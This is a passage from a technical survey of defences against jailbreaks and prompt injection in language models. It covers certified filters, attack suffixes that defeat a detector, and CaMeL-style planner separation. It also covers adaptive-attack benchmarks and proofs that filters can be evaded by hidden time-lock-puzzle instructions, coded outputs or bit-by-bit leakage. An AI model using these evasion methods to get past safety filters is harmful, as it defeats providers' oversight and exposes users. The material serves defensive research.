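The typo guarantee doesn't help the provider estimate the figure for B, which could be anything from 0 to 76.1 per cent. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to recognise harmful prompts. It detected all 120 harmful test prompts. A search that used the filter's weights then reduced the detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each prompt. Even a perfect typo guarantee for this filter would not have covered the attack, because such a guarantee covers only misspellings and the attack added new text.

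### Consistent answers can be harmful

An encoding can make a system's answers consistent across spellings, but those answers may still be wrong. If a chat model gives a harmful answer to a correctly spelled request, it is just as likely to give one to every misspelling with the same code. Attackers then gain nothing by adding typos, but they can still get the harmful answer with the correct spelling.

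Some models answer plain harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found this when they sent the same requests repeatedly to a small Llama 2 chat model. An encoding designed to remove typos has nothing to remove from such requests.

The same limit applies to erase-and-check, a method that Kumar and colleagues designed for harmful prompts with extra text added to them. In its simplest form, the method removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, it blocks the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the method removes up to 20. One of the versions it checks is then the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the method blocks the prompt no matter what text was added.

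This makes the guaranteed detection rate equal to the filter's detection rate on plain requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks. It was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with DistilBERT. The guarantee does not cover the 8 per cent of harmful requests that the Llama 2 filter misses even without added text. The 100 per cent figure comes from the same 120 test prompts, which belong to the collection that also supplied DistilBERT's harmful training examples, so the rate could be lower on other kinds of harmful requests.

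### Encoding for the filter or for the model

A provider could put the encoder in front of the input filter only. The filter would classify the encoded prompt, and the model would answer the text as the user typed it. The quality of the answers would stay the same, although the filter might block harmless prompts more often. The guarantee would cover the filter's decision. If the filter flags every encoding that the allowed typos can produce from a request, none of those typos gets the request past it.

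But the filter and the model would then receive different texts, and an attacker could exploit the difference. A request in a cipher or another language might reach the filter as little more than codes for unknown words, even though the model could understand the original. The provider could block prompts with many unknown words, but this would also block many harmless questions in other languages and a lot of computer code.

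Shared codes also cause problems. "Prison" is an allowed typo of "poison" because only one inner letter differs, so connected-component encodings must give the two words the same code. A filter that receives this code gets the same input for a question about prison as for the same question about poison. Agglomerative encodings can keep the words apart, but then a single typo can change the code.

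If the provider put the encoder in front of the model too, both would receive the same text, and the guarantee would extend to the reply. But the model would become less useful to every user, because RobEn's vocabulary contains at most 100,000 common English words, so the model could no longer repeat a rare surname or a file name.

The encoder would do more damage to programs and to text in other languages. The Python keyword "elif" is an allowed typo of "elf", so unless the vocabulary includes "elif", the encoder would replace it with the code for "elf". The French word "maison" (house) could become "mason" in the same way. Ordinary English would lose distinctions too. Connected-component encodings give "coat" and "cost" the same code, so "How much does this coat cost?" would contain the same code twice. A user who asked the model to correct the spelling in a letter would get little help,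 because the encoder would replace the misspellings before the model received them.

A larger vocabulary would reduce these losses but not remove them. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of only about 50,000 tokens, yet it can represent any string because it builds unfamiliar words from smaller pieces. This also means that a typo can change such a model's input. RobEn prevents this by not representing most strings exactly.

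A chat model would probably lose more accuracy than BERT did on the classification tasks. A classifier only needs enough of the text to choose a class, while a useful reply may depend on every name and number in the prompt.

### Rewording, re-splitting and filtering the prompt

Researchers have since tried many other ways of processing a prompt before the model reads it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied several simple ones, including the perplexity filter (the likelihood filter described earlier), paraphrasing and retokenisation. Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt. Retokenisation splits words differently from usual, which can disrupt an attack string that depends on a particular split.

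None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Paraphrasing resembles an encoding because it could turn many versions of a request into similar text. But nobody can list all the texts a paraphrasing model might produce, so RobEn's exact calculation cannot be applied to paraphrasing.

How well a perplexity filter protects a model depends heavily on the attacker's access. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. When attackers prepared their prompts against the model without the filter, the protected system refused 82 to 100 per cent of the requests, depending on the attack. It refused none when the attack had full access to both the model and the filter. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the percentages are approximate, but this can hardly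 explain a fall to zero.

Defences that alter the prompt at random did better in the full-access test, with refusal rates between 62 and 88 per cent across three models. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on these figures. They expected the true robustness to be low because the attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to change what a request appears to mean. They think the randomness made harmful prompts harder to find without making them rare. If so, only a mathematical guarantee can show how much protection these defences give.

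### Guarantees from random changes

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its original guarantee. It assumes that the attacker has added a string to a harmful request, and that the string stops working whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. If each of $N$ copies avoids the jailbreak with probability $p$, the probability that at least half of them do is

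$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. In their tests on two small open models, the attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but they didn't stop working at any particular point. One curve that they fitted to results for Llama 2 levels off at a success rate of 4.3 per cent, however many characters change. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one: once at least $k$ characters have changed, the string still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

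$$p\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X\ge k],$$

where $X$ is the number of characters in the attacker's string that the random changes hit.

In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. Tests of a known attack on Llama 2 suggest $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The probability that at least six of the random changes fall in the attacker's string is about 98 per cent, so $p$ is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability of protection above 99.99 per cent.

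This result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. If an attacker found a string that survived such changes 80 per cent of the time, the formula would guarantee only about a 3 per cent chance of protection. $\varepsilon$ is estimated from tests of known attacks, so the guarantee applies only to strings no sturdier than those tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the random copies during a call. Their guarantee is therefore much weaker than RobEn's, which needs neither condition.

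Chen and colleagues obtained a guarantee without any assumption about how attack strings behave, but it covers very small changes. They applied it to a detector, a model that scores how harmful a prompt is. In one version, the system hides each token with a probability of 10 per cent and averages the detector's score over many such copies. Suppose the original prompt has an average score of $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker replaces $d$ of its tokens. The two prompts look the same only in copies that hide all $d$ replaced tokens, which happens with probability $0.1^d$. The altered prompt's score is therefore at least

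$$s-(1-0.1^d).$$

Even if the original has the maximum score of 1, this bound is only 0.1 for one replaced token and 0.01 for two, so a detector that flags prompts with a score above 0.5 gets no guarantee. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so a prompt can count as harmful if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector and a million copies per prompt, the guarantee covered 2.00 replaced tokens on average, or 2.02 in a version that swaps tokens at random instead of hiding them. When the researchers recalculated some of their results with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average fell to zero.

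They chose the low threshold using a set of harmless prompts, but did not measure how many other harmless prompts it would block. Also, no provider could run GPT-4o a million times for every request. The result is therefore better evidence of what is mathematically possible than of a usable filter.

A guarantee of this type can't extend much further, because replacing a few tokens can remove a request's harmful meaning. The researchers estimate that a system could have a guarantee for 2.12 tokens on average while still judging prompts correctly. RobEn's guarantee allows changes to every word, but only small ones that leave the word recognisable to a reader, so neither guarantee implies the other.

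### Guarantees for added and deleted text

Erase-and-check avoids these sampling problems, but the number of filter runs it needs depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the added text comes at the end, the filter needs only one extra run for each token the method removes. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the method has to try removing every combination. In tests by Kumar and colleagues with DistilBERT, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Each extra run also adds to the risk that the filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake.

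The guarantee does not cover a misspelled or reworded request, because removing tokens can't restore the original words.

Edit-distance certificates cover any mix of added, deleted and replaced tokens. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a classifier that deletes random tokens from many copies of a text, classifies each copy and combines the results. Two texts that differ in a few tokens become identical once those tokens are deleted, so the classifier must treat them similarly. The developer can set the decision thresholds to favour robustness in one class over another, which is useful for a filter whose missed attacks do more harm than its false alarms. *CERT-ED* extended the method from two classes to more.

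*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, since a long text can lose more tokens and still be easy to classify. For the median text, its guarantees covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more variants than earlier ones. In a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that gain may amount to only about five edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of variants by roughly a million or more.

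These methods output a class label, so a provider could use them in a filter but not directly for a chat model's replies. The same is true of the character-level certificates by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which need only one run of the classifier per text.

### Normalising and decoding text

Unicode normalisation is the technique in everyday use that most resembles RobEn. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows several ways of writing essentially the same character. Normalisation converts them to one form. Its broader version, for example, turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary Latin letters.

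This is a robust encoding for a very small family of attacks. Using it has almost no downside, because most tasks don't need the information it removes. But it does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, so it would stop only some of the unusual characters that defeated RobEn in later tests.

Other systems try to undo larger disguises. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a decoding step and further training to LlamaGuard, a filter model from Meta. The decoding step reverses one common text encoding and a simple letter-shift cipher, and translates other languages into English. Against ten known attack methods, the full system stopped 92.09 per cent of jailbreak prompts, while LlamaGuard alone stopped 57.65 per cent.

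Most of this gain came from the training. Decoding alone raised the figure by 18.58 points, to about 76 per cent, while training alone raised it to 91.67 per cent. After training, decoding added only 0.42 points. The trained filter may have learned to recognise these disguises without reading the prompts they hide. Decoding could still help a harmless user who writes in another language, because the filter can then judge the prompt by its content instead of its form. Yang and colleagues offer no guarantee, and a decoder can reverse only the disguises that its developer anticipated.

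The following table compares the guarantees by the changes they cover. None of them covers rewording, translation or ciphers in general.

| Method | Typos | Added text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobEn | One inner typo in every word | None | Lost words and lower accuracy |
| SmoothLLM | None | Strings no sturdier than those tested | Several runs of the model |
| Hiding or swapping tokens at random | About two replaced tokens | None | Up to a million runs of the detector |
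| Erase-and-check | None | A fixed number of tokens | One filter run per shortened version |
| Random deletion | A few edited tokens | A few tokens | Many runs of the classifier |
| Unicode normalisation | None | None | Almost none |

### Where a spelling-level encoding is useful

Only RobEn protects against typos in every word, and it could work alongside erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker misspells a harmful request and adds up to 20 separate words at the end. If the system removes words from the end one at a time, it will eventually reach the misspelled request alone. The encoder then maps this request to an encoding from a known list. If the filter flags every encoding on the list, it catches all attacks of this kind. The combined guarantee follows from the two separate ones, though the filter's errors on plain requests would still limit it.

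Such an encoder works best in front of a narrow classifier that sorts short English texts into a few fixed classes and does not need rare names. It could, for example, sit in front of a filter for one category of abuse in an English-language customer service chatbot. Typos hurt RobEn only slightly on film reviews, which suggests that this could work. Given its poor results on RTE, the encoder is probably unsuitable for filters that depend on the reasoning in a text.

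A developer could also adapt the encoding to security by giving a typo shared by two words the code of the more dangerous word instead of the more frequent one. This makes sense for a filter because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, attackers have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. However, it would cause more false alarms for people who misspell the harmless word.

The provider would still need a second filter that reads the original text, to handle the names, languages and code that the encoder loses. If the system blocks a prompt whenever either filter flags it, the second filter can't weaken the typo guarantee. If each filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the two together wrongly block at most 2 per cent.

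## Can an encoding or a filter cover meaning as well as spelling?

RobEn's guarantee depends on how few codes an attacker can reach, and that argument is not specific to spelling. In principle, a developer could assign codes by meaning, so that every wording of a request got the same code. Such an encoding would cover rewording, translation and ciphers, which spelling-level methods do not.

### A channel small enough to check

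Suppose a system turns every prompt $x$ into one of $K$ codes, and the model behind it receives only the code. Let $C$ be the set of codes, $\alpha$ the encoder, $g(c)$ the model's fixed reply to code $c$, and $H$ the harm that a reply can do. Then

$$\max_{x} H(g(\alpha(x)))\le\max_{c\in C} H(g(c)).$$

The right-hand side covers only $K$ replies, even though the left-hand side covers every text that anyone could type, so the provider can read all the replies in advance and remove the harmful ones. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, whereas RobEn's holds for a stated family of typos.

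Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a system of this kind. The provider writes a list of approved templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people on a certain date, and a classifier picks the template that best fits what the user typed. The names and dates go into separate storage, and the model receives only placeholders. If the model always gives the same reply to the same template, the provider can replace the model with a lookup table. An attacker can still make the classifier pick the wrong template, but will only get a reply the provider has already approved.

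The list has to be short. If replies could depend on earlier turns, the provider would have to check every possible conversation, and 500 templates allow $500^4$, or 62.5 billion, conversations of four turns. Glukhov and colleagues concede that such checks may be impractical, and that a lookup table would be far less useful than a language model. Someone who wants help with a poem or an unusual software fault needs a reply that depends on details no list would contain.

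### From synonyms to sentences

An encoding that kept more of the text would be more useful. Jones and colleagues expected RobEn to extend to synonyms but thought inserted sentences and rearranged syntax would be harder.

Synonyms fit the method because the attacker still replaces one word at a time. The developer can link words that could replace each other and cluster them as before. But many words have several meanings, so chains of links can connect words that aren't synonyms. "Execute" can mean "run" or "kill", so connected-component encodings would give all three words the same code. "How do I run this process?" and "How do I kill this process?" would then be encoded identically. An encoder that used context could encode them differently, but an attacker could then change a word's code by changing the words around it. Jones and colleagues describe context-dependent stable encodings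 as an interesting technical challenge for future work.

Inserting a sentence adds new codes to the encoding, and an attacker can insert endlessly many different sentences. Rearranging the syntax changes the order of the codes. A developer could discard the order, but then "the bank owes the customer money" and "the customer owes the bank money" would have the same encoding.

### Rewriting the prompt with a model

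A provider might have one language model summarise the intent of each prompt and pass only the summary to the main model. Language models cope well with inserted and rearranged text, so different wordings would often lead to similar summaries. But the summariser has to read the attacker's text, which can mislead it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warns against chaining models in this way because a malicious prompt can make the first model repeat the attack in its output.

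Ordinary mistakes by a corrector or summariser also prevent a guarantee. Jones and colleagues note that a perfect typo corrector would in principle be better than their encodings, since it would preserve more distinctions and be just as stable. But real correctors sometimes choose the wrong word. A developer would have to run the corrector on every allowed version of a sentence to find out which wrong words an attacker could cause, and there are far too many versions to check. A summariser is even harder to check, because the allowed versions include every rewording of the request.

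The provider could make the summariser choose from a fixed list of intents. It could then check the reply to each intent, but the system would have the same limits as one built on templates.

### One question, two purposes

Suppose a carer asks which household medicines are dangerous in combination so she can store them separately, and someone who wants to poison a relative asks the same question. Only the carer should get an answer.

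A stable encoding would ignore the wording and give both requests the same code, so the system would have to treat them alike. A higher-fidelity encoding could preserve each person's stated reason, but the poisoner can copy the carer's reason, which makes the two texts identical.

This conflict is more serious than the word-level one because the right answer depends on a fact about the person, which the text may not contain. A typo usually leaves the right answer unchanged, so a better encoding can reduce the loss in that case. If a share $h$ of the people who send a certain text are honest, no rule based only on the text can treat more than a share $\max(h,1-h)$ of them correctly.

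If 999 in 1,000 people who send the same prompt are honest, the provider makes the fewest mistakes by answering everyone. Refusing everyone is better only if one harmful answer does more damage than 999 unnecessary refusals. That may be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but hardly of advice on storing medicines. To do better than either policy, the provider needs information from outside the prompt, such as the identity checks in OpenAI's reviewed access programme.

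### Can a filter recognise harmful meaning?

A filter that judges meaning also has to recognise harmful content in any form. Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that no filter can do this perfectly.

Their first argument applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, to requests or replies that contain programs. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether it ever deletes a file. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, so a filter can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones.

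The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't prove safe. Such a filter would let no harmful program through, but it would block many harmless ones.

Their second argument concerns output filters and applies even to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can write its answer in any code the user describes, and that the filter lacks information about which codes the user can read. It also requires that every coded version of a forbidden text be forbidden if the user can decode it.

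For any set of allowed texts and an equal number of forbidden ones, there is a code that turns each forbidden text into one of the allowed texts. The filter therefore can't rule out that any given allowed text is an encoded forbidden one, so its only consistent policies are to allow everything or to block everything.

This proof assumes that a filter should block any text that could contain a hidden message. For a cake recipe to contain weapon instructions, the user and the model would need a code that happened to turn those instructions into a cake recipe. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use codes that don't require knowing the instructions in advance, such as encryption. A filter could block encrypted text because it usually looks like random characters. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the proof also fails if the filter can read the prompt as well as the answer, because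 the prompt may contain the instruction to use a code.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could miss a harmful result spread over several answers. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt attack. In their example, a user requests the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, each part having ordinary uses, and then puts them together.

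Even if a filter allows only two different replies, each reply can carry one bit of information, equivalent to a yes or no. If the model follows an instruction to spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time, at eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter alone can prevent such leaks only if it allows a single reply. The attack works only if the instruction reaches the model, so a system with approved templates for both prompts and replies would not be vulnerable in the same way.

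Composition has limits as an attack because the attacker must know what to ask for and how to assemble the answers. For example, a model that supplies the alphabet has in a sense supplied every harmful text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. How much harmless answers help an attacker therefore depends on the subject and on what the attacker already knows. A provider can't judge this with a filter that examines one exchange at a time, but it has a better chance if it monitors requests over time.

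### Filters that are weaker than the model

Input filters must use little compute because they run on every prompt, so they are usually much smaller than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make a harmful prompt undetectable to the filter.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the value of

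$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a short cut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator can choose $t$ so that the model has time to finish but a much faster filter does not.

Ball and colleagues show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that can receive harmful instructions hidden in a puzzle inside prompts of the same kind. The model solves the puzzle to recover the instructions, then follows them. The filter can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. A likelihood filter wouldn't help because, unlike encrypted text, the prompts don't look like random characters.

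The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the model behaves in this special way. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived. Two further theorems drop the assumption about speed but require the model to cooperate with the attacker by using a secret or public key.

They also prove that, for any model, there is a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof defines a text as harmful if it contains a puzzle with a harmful solution, so the harm is hidden inside the text. In the usual jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants instructions in plain language, which an output filter can read.

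Ball and colleagues' last result covers filters that rewrite prompts. It draws on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain range of edits, a harmful prompt can survive a filter that makes only those edits. For example, a paraphrasing filter gives no protection if the watermark survives paraphrasing. But the theorem is conditional, because they say that fully provable watermarks don't yet exist.

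The theorems support the claim that no efficient external filter works for every possible model. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. The theorems don't show that every model has undetectable jailbreaks, and they assume that the filter can't use the model's weights. A provider has its own model's weights and can use them to build a probe, though probes have performed very unevenly in tests.

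The provider could also use a filter as powerful as the model, in which case the main theorem would not apply. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection makes sense for an outside party that distrusts someone else's model, but it is less convincing for a provider, which might run two copies of its own model and pay roughly twice as much for each request.

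### What it is worth to raise an attacker's costs

Impossibility results concern the best possible attacker, but real attackers have limited time, money and skill. A filter that makes attacks harder may stop most of them, even if an expert can still get past it. Glukhov and colleagues themselves accept that trained detectors can make attacks harder.

Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their result is contrived by pointing to 2016, when a thief used a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over 60 million dollars. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) provides more direct evidence, reporting successful attacks on unmodified commercial models that exploit the difference in power between a filter and its model. At least some attackers therefore have the resources to exploit this weakness.

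Attacks also take less effort once somebody has found a method, because others can copy it. If the first attacker needs 10,000 attempts and 1,000 people then use the method once each, the average is about 11 attempts per person. Making a method hard to find protects a provider best if the provider can detect and block the method before it spreads.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) rejects probabilistic defences more firmly. He argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. This is a good reason not to rely on a detector when an assistant has access to a bank account, but a weaker reason to remove a filter that stops most misuse when nothing better is available.

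### Separating the planner from the data

A better defense is possible against prompt injection, because the trusted request and the untrusted data come from different people. Willison's 2023 proposal uses two models. The planner reads the user's request and selects which tools to use, but is never given untrusted text. The reader processes emails and web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software connects the two.

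If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner has the software fetch the email and store it under a label. The planner then requests a summary of whatever has that label. The reader writes the summary, the software stores it under another label, and the planner has the software show it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary but can't reach the planner. Willison makes an exception that lets the planner see the reader's answer if it comes from a fixed set of categories, because the software can check it first.

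*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the protection formally. If the plan is fixed, an injection can't add an action to it. It can only make one of the reader's answers wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

A wrong answer from the reader can still do damage. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the document there even though its plan hadn't changed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives another example, in which the reader drafts an email reply and an injection puts private data or further instructions into the draft.

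*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tackles the problem of the wrong address. The planner writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each piece of data came from. An address that the reader found in an email counts as untrusted because the email is untrusted. A policy can then forbid the system to send anything to an untrusted address, or require it to ask the user first. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are asked for approval too often may start to approve everything.

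Tracking data is also not enough for some plans. Suppose a plan takes one of two branches depending on the reader's answer, and the attacker can see which one. An injection can make the answer depend on the contents of private notes. The branch then reveals one bit about the notes, even if the system never sends them anywhere. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that follow only the data miss this leak.

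### Restricting data to fixed types

Some tasks require the planner to act on the content of the data. For these, a developer can let the reader send back a few values of fixed types. Willison describes an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. An attacker can use a malicious file to get that file sent to the accounts department, but can't use it to give the assistant any other instruction.

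In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, and tested it on three assistants. In the shopping assistant, the reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A review can therefore produce only 121 different messages, whatever its author writes. The calendar assistant receives meeting times from a fixed list, and the bug-fixing assistant receives file numbers, line numbers and categories of fault.

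The table gives their results as percentages. Attack success is measured per product for the shopping assistant, per email exchange for the calendar assistant and per run for the bug-fixing assistant.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, fixed types | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, fixed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
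| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The shopping and calendar assistants lost no performance, because their planners need only a few scores or times. The bug-fixing assistant completed about a third fewer tasks, because bug descriptions contain useful details that don't fit into numbers and categories. This is the same conflict between stability and fidelity, and how much it reduces performance depends on the task.

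Jacob and colleagues tested each assistant with one fixed injection text, which would be weak evidence that a filter works. Here the protection comes from the types, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The strength of that protection varies. A developer could check all 121 messages about a review, but not every combination of file and line numbers. The bug-fixing assistant's guarantee depends on the claim that numbers can't express an instruction. A long list of numbers could spell out text, so Jacob and colleagues also limit list length.

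Fixed types don't prevent lies, so a dishonest reviewer can still cause a low score. The shopping assistant reduces the effect by using the median of all reviews. Jacob and colleagues place such deception outside the scope of their defence.

### What the separation costs

Tests by other researchers show CaMeL's drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares it with a rival system on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival completed 59. The rival's developers tested their own adaptation of CaMeL, so the gap may overstate CaMeL's disadvantage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, also reports a substantial loss of usefulness that varies considerably between models.

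Much of CaMeL's security comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), also written by a rival system's developers, reports tests in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with one of the tested models, so splitting the assistant into two models was not enough to stop those attacks.

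Two other attacks succeeded without policies on a task in which the user told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said. A defence that separates data from instructions cannot do so when the user has asked the assistant to obey the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems struggle with largely the same few cases, and takes this as a sign that such defences have reached a semantic limit.

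Assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen are a harder test, because each step depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version in which the planner prepares for many possible screens. With large commercial models, it kept up to 57 per cent of the original performance. An attacker could still control what the reader reported and so steer the assistant into a branch of the plan that served the attacker. All the branches were legitimate, but the one chosen could be wrong for the situation.

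### When the user is the attacker

All these designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy. Willison states this assumption, and Jacob and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their defence. In a jailbreak, the hostile text is the user's request. The planner must read the request to do its job, so the provider can't confine that text to a model without tools.

The separation also blocks actions that the user didn't ask for, so an injection that tries to send a file to a stranger fails. This doesn't stop a jailbreaker, who has asked for the harmful answer, and the text alone may be harmful without any further action. Tracking where the data came from doesn't help if it goes to the person who requested it.

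A provider could restrict the user's input to fixed types, as the template system does, which can work for a service that only books appointments or reports account balances. In a general chat model, this would remove the free conversation that customers pay for. Providers of such models therefore rely on filters and refusal training, both based largely on examples of attacks.

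## Do defences built from known attacks stop new ones?

Developers usually build filters, and train models to refuse, using examples of harmful prompts and known attacks. They hope the system will also stop attacks that have nothing in common with the examples except their purpose. The generalisation gap is the difference between a system's performance on attacks like its examples and its performance on other attacks. All machine-learning systems have this gap, but attackers look for whatever a security filter's examples left out.

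### New versions of old templates

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 published jailbreak methods against nine language models and measured the share of 160 forbidden questions that each method got answered. They repeated the tests with eight external defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small Meta classifier that looks for signs of a jailbreak. The table gives average success rates for seven of the methods, in per cent.

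| Method | Starting point | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Human-written template | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Human-written template | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Human-written template | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | Automated search for a string | 57 | 12 | 2 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by a language model | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| TAP | Repeated rewriting by a language model | 65 | 59 | 19 |
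| DrAttack | Harmless-looking synonyms | 63 | 57 | 36 |

LAA was the most successful attack when no defence was used, but Prompt-Guard stopped it completely. LAA, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz all vary jailbreak templates that people wrote by hand, so their prompts look alike. Prompt-Guard could generalise to new variants of these templates, but it made little difference to PAIR, TAP and DrAttack, which need no template and produce more varied and natural text.

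Some of the remaining successes did not require a jailbreak. With no attack and no defence, the models answered 42 per cent of the forbidden questions on average, because the set includes subjects such as political campaigning that providers forbid but models seldom refuse. Prompt-Guard is unlikely to flag a politely reworded question of that kind. The 59 per cent for TAP therefore overstates how much serious harm got past the filter. But the attacks tested were general methods, and an attacker who tuned one to the eight defences would probably do better.

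### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest test with tuned attacks is the one by Nasr and colleagues, which they presented at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. They attacked 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
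- Training defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign target injections.
- The filters were Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard (from Meta) and Model Armor, a commercial Google product.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON hides a dummy task, and Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel treats the input as an attack.

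The researchers chose an attack for each defence. In the search attack, one language model writes the injections and another scores the results from 1 to 10, using up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model itself learns from its scores. It also receives the section of the research paper explaining how the defence works.

They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark for models that use tools. Each cell in the three middle columns gives the success rate of a fixed injection, then that of the search attack. Meta SecAlign appears as a column because it is a model, and the other defences can be added to it. All figures are percentages.

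| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign | Harmless tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 5 → 96 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 1 → 99 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 4 → 99 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 6 → 94 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 0 → 64 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 4 → 95 | 72 |
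| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 4 → 82 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 84 | 58 |

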